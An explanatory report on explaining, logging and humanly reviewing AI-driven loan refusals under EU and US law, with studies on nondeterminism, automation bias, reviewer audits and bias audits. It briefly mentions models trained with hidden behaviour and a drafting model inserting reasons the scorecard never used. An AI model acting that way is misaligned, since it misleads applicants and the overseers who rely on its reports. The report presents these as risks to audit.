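To use SHAP on a loan file, the lender would first have to decide what counts as a factor. A single word is usually too small to be a reason, and a whole bank statement is too large. If the lender chose paragraphs, an exact calculation for 30 of them would take about 1.07 billion runs of the model for each reference file. Sampling would reduce this number. However, a debt mentioned in three places could still look irrelevant, because deleting one mention may not change the model's output.

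Removing paragraphs from a file also makes it an unusual document. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation that depends on masking words as valid only if developers trained the model on text with similar gaps. Without that training, the lender may be measuring how the model handles unusual files.

Interpretability researchers look for causes in the model's internal calculations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that translate those calculations into words or labelled features. A second model read a transcript and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the first model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

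The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model. They may therefore be more useful for auditing a model than for explaining one refusal. But using them requires access to the model's internals, which a lender renting a model doesn't have.

Rerunning the model with edited text is more promising. Karvonen and colleagues found that one model misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two parameters. An automated investigation that ran several such experiments cost about $1 to $2. At that price, a lender would pay $131 to $262 a day to investigate 131 daily refusals, though long loan files could cost more.

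Suppose a model refuses our applicant in 27 of 30 runs, but in only 6 of 30 after the lender changes her card balance to €1,000 throughout the file. This is much better evidence that the balance mattered than an explanation written by the model. But it covers only the changes that were tested, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations written from such experiments are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The model also approved the application in three of the 30 runs on the unchanged file, although the lender refused it, so the same file can get different decisions.

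### Why the same file can get different answers

A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "refuse" has a probability of 52% and "approve" 48%, two applicants with identical files could easily get different decisions. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and when it is zero, the software always picks the most probable word.

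Even at a temperature of zero, a language model's output can vary, because computers round their results and the order of addition can therefore change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, since it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the vendor's servers are. The servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added. This makes tiny differences in the results, which can reverse a close choice between two words and so change the rest of the text. In one Thinking Machines test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*.

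Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the temperature at zero and changed only the type and number of processors and the batch size. One small model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these setups. More precise arithmetic almost eliminated the variation.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences hardly matter for words with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. Decisions on borderline applicants may therefore be the hardest to reproduce, and these applicants also have good reason to complain.

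Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested whether seven commercial models gave the same verdict when sent the same request repeatedly. Suzuki used each model through two services and sent each of the 14 combinations the same 70 requests, five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether documents about a medical device met a requirement. For 12 of the 14 combinations, the verdict changed on at least one request. The least consistent combination gave differing verdicts on 18 of the 70 requests within a single day.

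The cited evidence changed more often than the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, used through Anthropic's own service, changed its verdict on 11 requests but cited different passages on 23. Setting the temperature to zero was rarely possible, because eight of the combinations of model and service rejected the setting and four accepted it without applying it.

Repeated runs disagree at similar rates on other tasks. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two identical runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records, or 8.3%. The runs kept similar totals, 493 and 509 records, so a lender that monitored only its approval rate would miss this kind of variation. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports that research agents that analysed the same financial data twice reached different conclusions 12% to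 20% of the time, depending on the model. None of these tasks is lending, so a lender should measure its own rate, for example by running 200 old files five times each.

### Changed models and changed documents

Vendors retire model versions on a few months' notice, and Suzuki cites evidence that models have changed while keeping the same name. Customers can also lose track of the version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of a model in its main experiments and did not log which version answered. Output can also vary with the service used to reach the model. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages on 11 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service, but on only one through Amazon's.

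Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. If our lender revises its lending policy in April, rerunning a March decision in November will use the wrong policy. Keeping the old documents may not be enough, because the search can return different passages. When Suzuki rebuilt one search index from the same data, 3 of 33 searches gave different results.

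A lender can avoid most of this variation by running an openly available model itself. Suzuki built such a system, with software that makes each result independent of the other requests. Repeating all 776 assessments on the same type of processor produced identical output, but switching to another type changed 34 verdicts. The software also made one test run take 18% longer. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced these results yet. A reproducible system can still wrongly refuse an applicant, and it would repeat that error every time.

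### What the log has to contain

A lender's log of a scorecard decision can be short. If the lender uses a language model, the log needs enough detail to show what the model received and did, even if nobody can reproduce the answer.

| Item | What to store | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions and the applicant's documents | Did the model receive her neighbourhood or religion? |
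| Retrieved text | The passages themselves, with source and date | Which lending policy did the model have? |
| Model | Exact version and service; for the lender's own model, also the model file, software and processor type | Has the model changed since March? |
| Settings | Temperature and other settings, and whether the service accepted them | Was the choice of words random? |
| Tool calls | Inputs, result, time and any error for each call | Did the calculator receive the right income? |
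| Output | The full answer and any reasoning the vendor supplies | Did the letter match the answer? |
| Human edits | Draft and final text, with the editor and time | Who removed or added a reason? |

Tool calls are the most important part of an agent's log. Suppose an agent reads a monthly income of €2,800 on a payslip but enters €280 in the affordability calculator. If the log contains only the calculator's result, it will show that the applicant failed the test, and the calculator will appear to have worked correctly. If the log also contains the input, anyone can compare it with the payslip and find the mistake.

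When several agents share a task, one agent's summary becomes the next one's evidence, so the audit trail needs a separate entry for each handoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for the whole chain, from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects.

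### What an outside vendor can supply

The Home Office's summarising tool uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's platform, with data stored in Amazon's cloud, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). Reconstructing a single summary could therefore require information from three companies.

A lender that rents a model can itself save everything it sends to the model and receives back. If the vendor offers fixed versions, the lender can request one instead of the latest version and record the version named in each response. It cannot see the vendor's hardware or how busy the servers were. Vendors of closed models often provide only a summary of the model's reasoning, so even a complete log may lack the original reasoning.

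Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. This documentation is useful when choosing a model, but it does not explain individual answers.

A small lender may lack the bargaining power to negotiate a contract that guarantees notice of model changes or access to retired versions. If it uses an openly available model, it can store its own copy.

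### Three designs for the lender

In one design, the language model reads the applicant's whole file and decides. The lender can log this thoroughly but would struggle to describe the procedure "actually applied", as the GDPR requires, or to name the principal reasons for a refusal, as US law requires. The model's own explanation of its decision is unreliable, and rerunning it with changes shows only which of those changes affect the outcome. For credit refusals, this design carries a serious legal risk that better prompts are unlikely to remove.

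Alternatively, the model could extract facts from the file and pass them to a fixed rule, such as a scorecard. It might find the card balance, the limit, the opening date of the oldest account and any late payments, and quote the passage for each. Ordinary software can check that each quotation appears in the file, and the scorecard then adds up the points.

Extraction is not perfectly repeatable either, but the lender can store the extracted figures, check them against the documents, and rerun the scorecard without running the model again. Models also tend to be more consistent about facts than about reasons. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a model answered the same questions about one paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, its answers to factual questions scored 0.921 on average, and its justifications scored 0.551.

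If the model misclassified a returned transfer between the applicant's own accounts as a late payment, the letter would list one late payment on 14 January, and she could prove there was none. If the model had made the whole decision, a sentence about "financial discipline" might have hidden the same mistake.

This works only if the extracted items are facts a clerk could verify. If the lender asks the model to rate the stability of her employment from 1 to 10, the model is again making part of the decision, and the lender cannot reliably explain the rating.

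In the most cautious design, the lender keeps the scorecard and its usual data, and uses the language model only to draft the letter. The reasons come from the scorecard, so the lender knows them before the model writes anything. The model could still add a plausible reason that the scorecard never used, such as low income. Software should therefore either insert the reasons and figures itself or check the draft for missing and added ones before the letter goes out.

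| Duty | Model decides | Model extracts facts, rule decides | Model only drafts the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the procedure actually applied (GDPR) | Doubtful | Yes, if the letter gives the extracted facts and explains the rule | Yes, from the scorecard |
| State the principal reasons (US) | Doubtful, even with reruns | Yes, from the points | Yes, if the letter matches the points |
| Keep logs (AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
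| Reproduce the decision | Only with a stored model and a fixed setup | Yes, from the stored facts | Yes |
| Find and correct a wrong fact | Difficult | Yes, by checking the quoted passage | Yes, by checking the scorecard's inputs |

A lender whose scorecard already receives all its data in structured form gains little from extraction. A template could also write most of its letters, so the model would mainly help with translation or answering applicants' follow-up questions. Extraction is more valuable where the facts are in bank statements and payslips that a clerk would otherwise have to read.

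## Having a person review the decision

Whichever design the lender chooses, a clerk can look at the refusal before it goes out, and a reviewer can reconsider it after the applicant complains. European law treats these as separate jobs. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover the clerk's job, which the Act calls human oversight, and Article 22(3) of the GDPR covers the reviewer's.

### Oversight before the decision

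*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" a result. The vendor must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendations. The vendor can build some measures into the product, such as a screen that shows the date of each figure, and leave others to the lender.

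The lender must then choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authority.

Neither article requires a person to approve each refusal. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification. A lender could therefore let the software refuse applicants on its own while an employee watches for unusual results. That might satisfy the AI Act, but under the GDPR those refusals would still be solely automated.

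The duty on automation bias falls mainly on the vendor, although the lender controls many of its causes, such as how many files each clerk gets. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division and doubts that authorities can enforce a duty to raise awareness. An inspector can check that the training covered automation bias, but not whether a clerk remembers it while reviewing files.

### Reconsideration after a complaint

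When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to make solely automated decisions, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the affected person express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. If the organisation relies on a national law instead, that law must provide the safeguards. Under the GDPR's general deadline, the organisation has one month to respond, with two more for complex requests.

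California lets a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out, and Colorado requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable. Federal credit rules entitle an applicant in Ohio to the reasons for a decision, but not to have anyone reconsider it.

Reviewing a decision later doesn't change how the lender made it. If software refuses 131 applicants and an employee reconsiders the two who complain, the lender has still made 131 solely automated decisions and needs a legal basis for all of them.

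### Authority, competence, time and information

The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance is more detailed than the European test of authority and competence. According to Digital Policy Alert, the authority asks for manageable workloads, suitable timing, clear screens, and assessors who consider relevant factors that the algorithm left out.

A reviewer's formal authority to change an automated decision may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers could change the category it assigned. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* explains that heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often prevented them from doing so. The Polish digital rights group Panoptykon reported that advisers changed the category in fewer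 than one case in 100.

Fear of blame also affects how employees review decisions. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that employees may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation later proves right. When a loan clerk approves someone the software rejected and the borrower defaults, the mistake appears in the accounts under the clerk's name, whereas an applicant who is wrongly refused goes elsewhere and the lender never finds out. A lender that wants real review has to tell its staff that it will not punish reasonable overrides that turn out badly.

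The reviewer also needs to see the data behind the software's answer, such as the card balance and its date, so that they can ask whether the balance is still correct. "Score 140, pass mark 180" alone gives the reviewer no basis for disagreeing.

### Uber, Ola and the team in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal assessed Uber's claim that its staff had decided to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The closures ended the drivers' work through the app. Uber said that software using dozens of rules had only raised the suspicion, and that two members of its risk team had then made the decision under protocols that required them to look at other facts, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

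In 2021, the lower court had found "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the claim. De Clercq reports that the court relied on Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before closing an account.

For three of the drivers, the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation Biber (2024) gives in *Between Humans and Machines*. The messages to these drivers were general and named no specific conduct. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees in Kraków had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also could not point to examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether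 to close the account.

The remaining driver lost because the court considered it plausible that a person had really been involved. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the message it sent him described what he had allegedly done.

Uber claimed that two employees reviewed every case, but the number of reviewers didn't decide the outcome. One conversation with the driver persuaded the court more than an internal protocol did, because it gave the employees information that the software lacked. Uber told the press that the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes", and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers between 2018 and 2020. That may be true, but if its processes are robust, Uber should be able to produce records of them.

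A linked judgment the same day concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company, which used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. WageIndicator reports that the court again required human monitoring to be more than a token act. The court ordered Ola to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge a decision. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, adds that the court rejected both companies' attempts to withhold information about fraud detection as trade secrets.

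Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Even a reviewer with authority and time may not notice that the software is wrong. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or one that discriminated.

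In one study, professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their choices, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In follow-up interviews, they tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and they needed clearer guidance on when to override the system.

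A refusal that is part of a discriminatory pattern can look reasonable by itself, and a clerk who sees one file at a time has nothing to compare it with. Case-by-case review is better for finding errors such as a wrong card balance than for finding discrimination, which requires statistics on many decisions. Evidence on fairness is also still limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who studied human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions, note that few researchers have compared all three.

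Experienced reviewers are better at catching wrong suggestions, but they still miss many. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20% and 46% respectively. Medical images are harder to judge than card balances, but the radiologists were specialists working in their own field.

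### Whether explanations help the reviewer

Knowing the software's reasons does not necessarily help a reviewer catch more of its mistakes. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments with 3,800 people who estimated flat prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The Parliament Magazine describes a later experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a bad algorithm's recommendations even when they received an explanation of how it worked.

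Other experiments suggest that the kind of explanation matters. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published five studies in which 731 people worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. In the loan case, "high card use" gives the reviewer a reason to agree but no figure to check. "€4,600 on 31 January, source: credit bureau" is more useful because she can check it, though it includes less about the model.

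When reviewers see the AI's answer also affects how much they rely on it. In a 2021 study, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than displaying an explanation did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a lender that chooses software based on staff preference may get a less effective design.

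In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the better judge, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. Adding explanations made no clear difference. Review can still be useful when the reviewer has information that the software never received, such as a card statement the reviewer asked for. Most experiments give the person and the AI the same material.

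### Green's objection and the reply

The computer scientist Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can supervise algorithms, although most of the evidence suggests otherwise. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they let a government defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and because the official takes the blame when something goes wrong with a system that somebody else chose.

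Green would make the institution responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

The Parliament Magazine published the opposing argument that human oversight can work and that the AI Act should therefore require tests of it. The examples include child welfare workers who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from an autonomous car when it was in danger. The final text of Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not require anyone to test it.

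Both positions demand evidence, but they differ most over what to do when the review fails a test. Supporters of testing would redesign the review and try again, while Green would ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Redesign is a sensible first response for a points scorecard, because a clerk can check all four facts. But Green's question is better for a language model that reads the whole file and decides, because the reviewer has no calculation to check. The EDPS supports part of his argument in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until someone has fixed it.

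### The refused applicant's complaint

Suppose the applicant in Ireland notices the date beside the card balance in her refusal letter. On 8 March, two days after the refusal, she sends the lender the card statement showing her February payment and asks for a person to reconsider the decision.

The lender gives the case to a senior loan officer who had no part in the refusal. The GDPR doesn't expressly require a different person, but clerk 17 approved the refusal and has a reason to defend it. The officer reads the applicant's letter and statement and notes the result she would expect before she opens the record of the decision, which contains the inputs, their dates, the points and the pass mark. As the EDPS recommends, her screen hides details she doesn't need, such as the applicant's religion if it appears in a bank statement.

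What she can change depends on the complaint. The table includes two others that the applicant might have made.

| The applicant's argument | What the officer checks | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The card balance was out of date | The card statement against the bureau's figure | Correct the balance, rerun scorecard 3.2 and approve the loan at 190 points |
| The bureau missed eight years of credit history abroad | Records from the foreign bank | Approve despite the score of 140, because counting those years would give 185 |
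| A pass mark of 180 is too high | Whether the lender applied its policy correctly | Refer the question to whoever sets the policy |

In the first case, better input data fixes the result. The second case needs judgement because the scorecard cannot accept foreign records. A person adds most here, and HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, also considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. If the officer's instructions allow her only to correct data and rerun the model, she has no real authority over this complaint. In the third case, it is reasonable that one employee cannot change the pass mark for everybody, but she should be able to report a problem without risk to herself.

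The officer approves the loan. She leaves the original entry of 140 points unchanged and adds a new one with the statement, the corrected balance, the second score, her reasons, her name and the time she spent. Changing the old entry would have hidden the lender's mistake. She also reports the outdated balance, because the same error may have affected other applicants.

If she had confirmed the refusal, her reply should have addressed the statement. "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands" could be sent in response to any complaint, much like Uber's messages to its drivers.

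### Figures that expose a formal review

The EDPS checklist recommends measuring how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect, limiting their workload, auditing a sample of the logs (10%, for example), and planting errors to see which reviewers notice them. At 10%, our lender would audit about 13 of its 131 daily refusals, along with some approvals.

Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 real refusals before the letters go out. The lender also slips in 100 copies of old files. Fifty contain a planted error, such as a card balance with an extra zero, and 50 are sound refusals. No letters go out for the copies, so the test cannot harm an applicant.

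| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 11 minutes | 40 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Real refusals overturned | 18 | 0 | 60 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 41 | 2 | 9 |
| Sound copies overturned, out of 50 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

B's review is a formality. The time alone suggests this, because nobody can compare a file with its sources in 40 seconds. But a long review time is only weak evidence of a real review, since the reviewer may have just left the file open.

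B's record of no overturned refusals looks bad too, though how bad depends on the software. If a share e of the refusals is wrong and the reviewer catches a share c of those, the chance of overturning none out of n is:

(1 − e × c)ⁿ

If 2% of refusals are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, the chance of the reviewer catching none in 1,000 refusals is about 1 in 23,000. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 61%, so a conscientious reviewer could easily have a record like B's. A lender with very accurate software therefore needs to plant errors to show that its reviewers are paying attention.

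C overturned 18% of the files with planted errors and 14% of the sound ones, which is barely better than picking files at random. A manager who counted only overturned refusals would still rate C best, and a target for overrides would reward the same behaviour. The test also needs enough planted errors, because a reviewer who catches only half on average would find all five in a set of five once in 32 tests.

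The checklist also recommends another useful test, which is to have reviewers decide some cases without seeing the software's answer. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the software on 164 of 200 old files when its answer is hidden, and on 198 of 200 similar files when it is shown. Seeing the answer apparently changed the reviewer's decision in about 34 cases. Sometimes the software will have been right, so the lender should look at those cases before drawing conclusions.

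The lender should count complaints separately from ordinary refusals. People who complain have often found something wrong, so a reviewer's rejection of 400 complaints in a row requires more explanation than a clerk's approval of 400 ordinary refusals.

Reviewer A's figures also give an estimate of how many of the software's refusals are wrong. If all 18 overturned refusals were wrong, and A catches real errors as often as planted ones (82%), then about 22 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong and A missed four of them. At 131 refusals a day, roughly one person every two days would be wrongly refused even after review. Asking the credit bureau for newer balances would probably help more of these people than hiring another reviewer.

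## Proving compliance to inspectors, auditors and courts

The lender produces the figures on its reviewers itself, so outsiders will want to check them. How much they can check depends on who they are. A data protection authority can enter the lender's offices, while an auditor hired by the lender can see only what the contract allows.

### Who may demand what

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority audit the lender, see all the personal data and order the lender to hand over any information the authority needs. The authority can also inspect premises and equipment under national procedural rules. It can start an investigation without a complaint. Afterwards it can impose a fine, ban the processing or order the lender to answer an applicant's request.

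Under the AI Act, a regulated lender's market surveillance authority is normally its financial supervisor. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor must give that authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity, and only after checks based on the data and documents have failed or proved insufficient.

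An inspector needs the model file more than the source code to rerun a refusal by a machine-learned model, but the article on access doesn't mention the model file. The inspector would probably have to request it under the general powers in EU market surveillance law.

An equality body investigating discrimination can also obtain documents. Since this year's amendments, it requests them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the vendor or lender where necessary. According to the amending regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, such bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. If the documents don't settle the matter, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. Going through the authority spares companies some duplicate requests but makes the equality body depend on a financial supervisor with other priorities.

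If the vendor built both the credit system and the language model it uses, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor, and the national authority still supervises the lender. The AI Office can demand explanations of the system and order a company to preserve documents. It generally has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty, so an investigation may start long after a company has lawfully deleted its logs.

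In an American court, discovery lets each side question witnesses, often under an order that keeps trade secrets confidential. European courts generally allow less discovery. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Bank supervisors and model risk

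American bank examiners have reviewed credit models for years, mainly to protect the bank. Their main reference was SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 under which banks were expected to document a model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026, and two other banking agencies issued the same text.

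The new guidance still describes useful evidence. A bank would normally validate a model before first using it. Validation includes checking the model's design and assumptions, comparing its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring it once it is in use. The guidance also retains "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. Vendor models need validation too, even though the bank may not receive their code or data.

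But the guidance is less demanding than its predecessor. It says little about documentation beyond noting that adequate records help. It is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although examiners can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It does not cover generative or agentic AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an article by the consulting firm CRA, reports that the banking agencies planned to ask for information on both.

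Validation may also miss errors that matter to applicants, because the guidance defines model risk by its possible financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses a few good customers every week might cost the bank very little and pass validation easily. An Ohio bank should keep its validation report for examiners, but the report would not prove that the reasons in any refusal letter were true.

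### How a vendor assesses its own system

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment. For credit scoring, hiring and most other uses in Annex III, it does this by itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system satisfies Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on data, logging and human oversight.
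3. It checks that the design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated to check compliance. Even then, a provider that fully applies harmonised standards can usually choose to assess its own system.

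The reason for this arrangement, according to the Act's preamble, is that outside certifiers have mostly worked on product safety, where the risks are different. That is a fair reason for starting cautiously, and the Commission can require outside assessment for other uses later. But the vendor assesses its own system, so the first independent check may come after thousands of refusals. The declaration is the vendor's signed statement, and the vendor is responsible for it. It doesn't cover the lender's own duties, such as explaining a decision under Article 86.

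Some vendors won't have a declaration, because unchanged models that were lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt. An inspector who visits our lender in 2028 should therefore ask early when the vendor first sold the model and what has changed since.

### Independent audits

"Independently audited" can mean several things. The table compares the checks that a company might show to an inspector.

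| Check | What the assessor sees | Who pays | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own conformity assessment | Everything the vendor has | The vendor | Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act |
| Notified body, for some biometric systems | Documentation and data, and the trained model if other checks are not enough | The vendor | The same articles |
| Bank's model validation | The bank's records and whatever a vendor supplies | The bank | The bank's own policy, informed by guidance |
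| New York City bias audit | Usually results by sex and race, without the vendor's model or training data | The employer, in most cases | A required calculation, with no pass mark |

New York City's audit requirement has produced the most public evidence. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has prohibited employers in the city from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

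The required figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

For tools that give scores, the audit instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference in who gets selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men. The audit reports a ratio of 1.0, but the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

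### What New York's law produced

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules a human conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the software meets one of these conditions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer was exempt, unaware of the law, or hiding a bad result.

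Employers have a reason to hide an audit that shows a disparity. The study puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while publishing the audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. This may partly explain why nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 86% of these, they could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. Most used real hiring data, often pooled from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. A few used invented data, including one set of scores from a random number generator. Some employers and auditors posted the new year's audit at the same web address, which erased the old one.

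Missing data caused the most serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation left these people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between:

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

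In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and none was selected, the women's rate falls to 40 / 150, or 27%, and their ratio to 0.53. If all were selected, the rate is 60% and the ratio 1.2. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves many of the audits inconclusive.

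New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff called the city's hotline to report an issue with a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

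The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would help because they could show whether a tool was covered by the law. But the agency also needs a way to find employers that have published nothing. A public register of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would preserve old reports, though it would not reveal an employer that had wrongly exempted itself.

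### Asking companies for an explanation

Before the GDPR applied, Clive Norris, Xavier L'Hoiry and colleagues tested compliance with European law by sending 184 access requests for personal data to organisations in ten European countries. They failed to obtain the data in 43% of cases. In 71%, the organisation either ignored their question about automated decisions or gave an answer that didn't comply with the law.

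Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Between 19% and 26% of the vendors did not reply or could not be reached, and the share that fulfilled the request ranged from 15% to 53% across the rounds. Compliance improved around the time the GDPR took effect and then fell again. In each round, 7% to 13% of replies contained deceptive or misleading statements.

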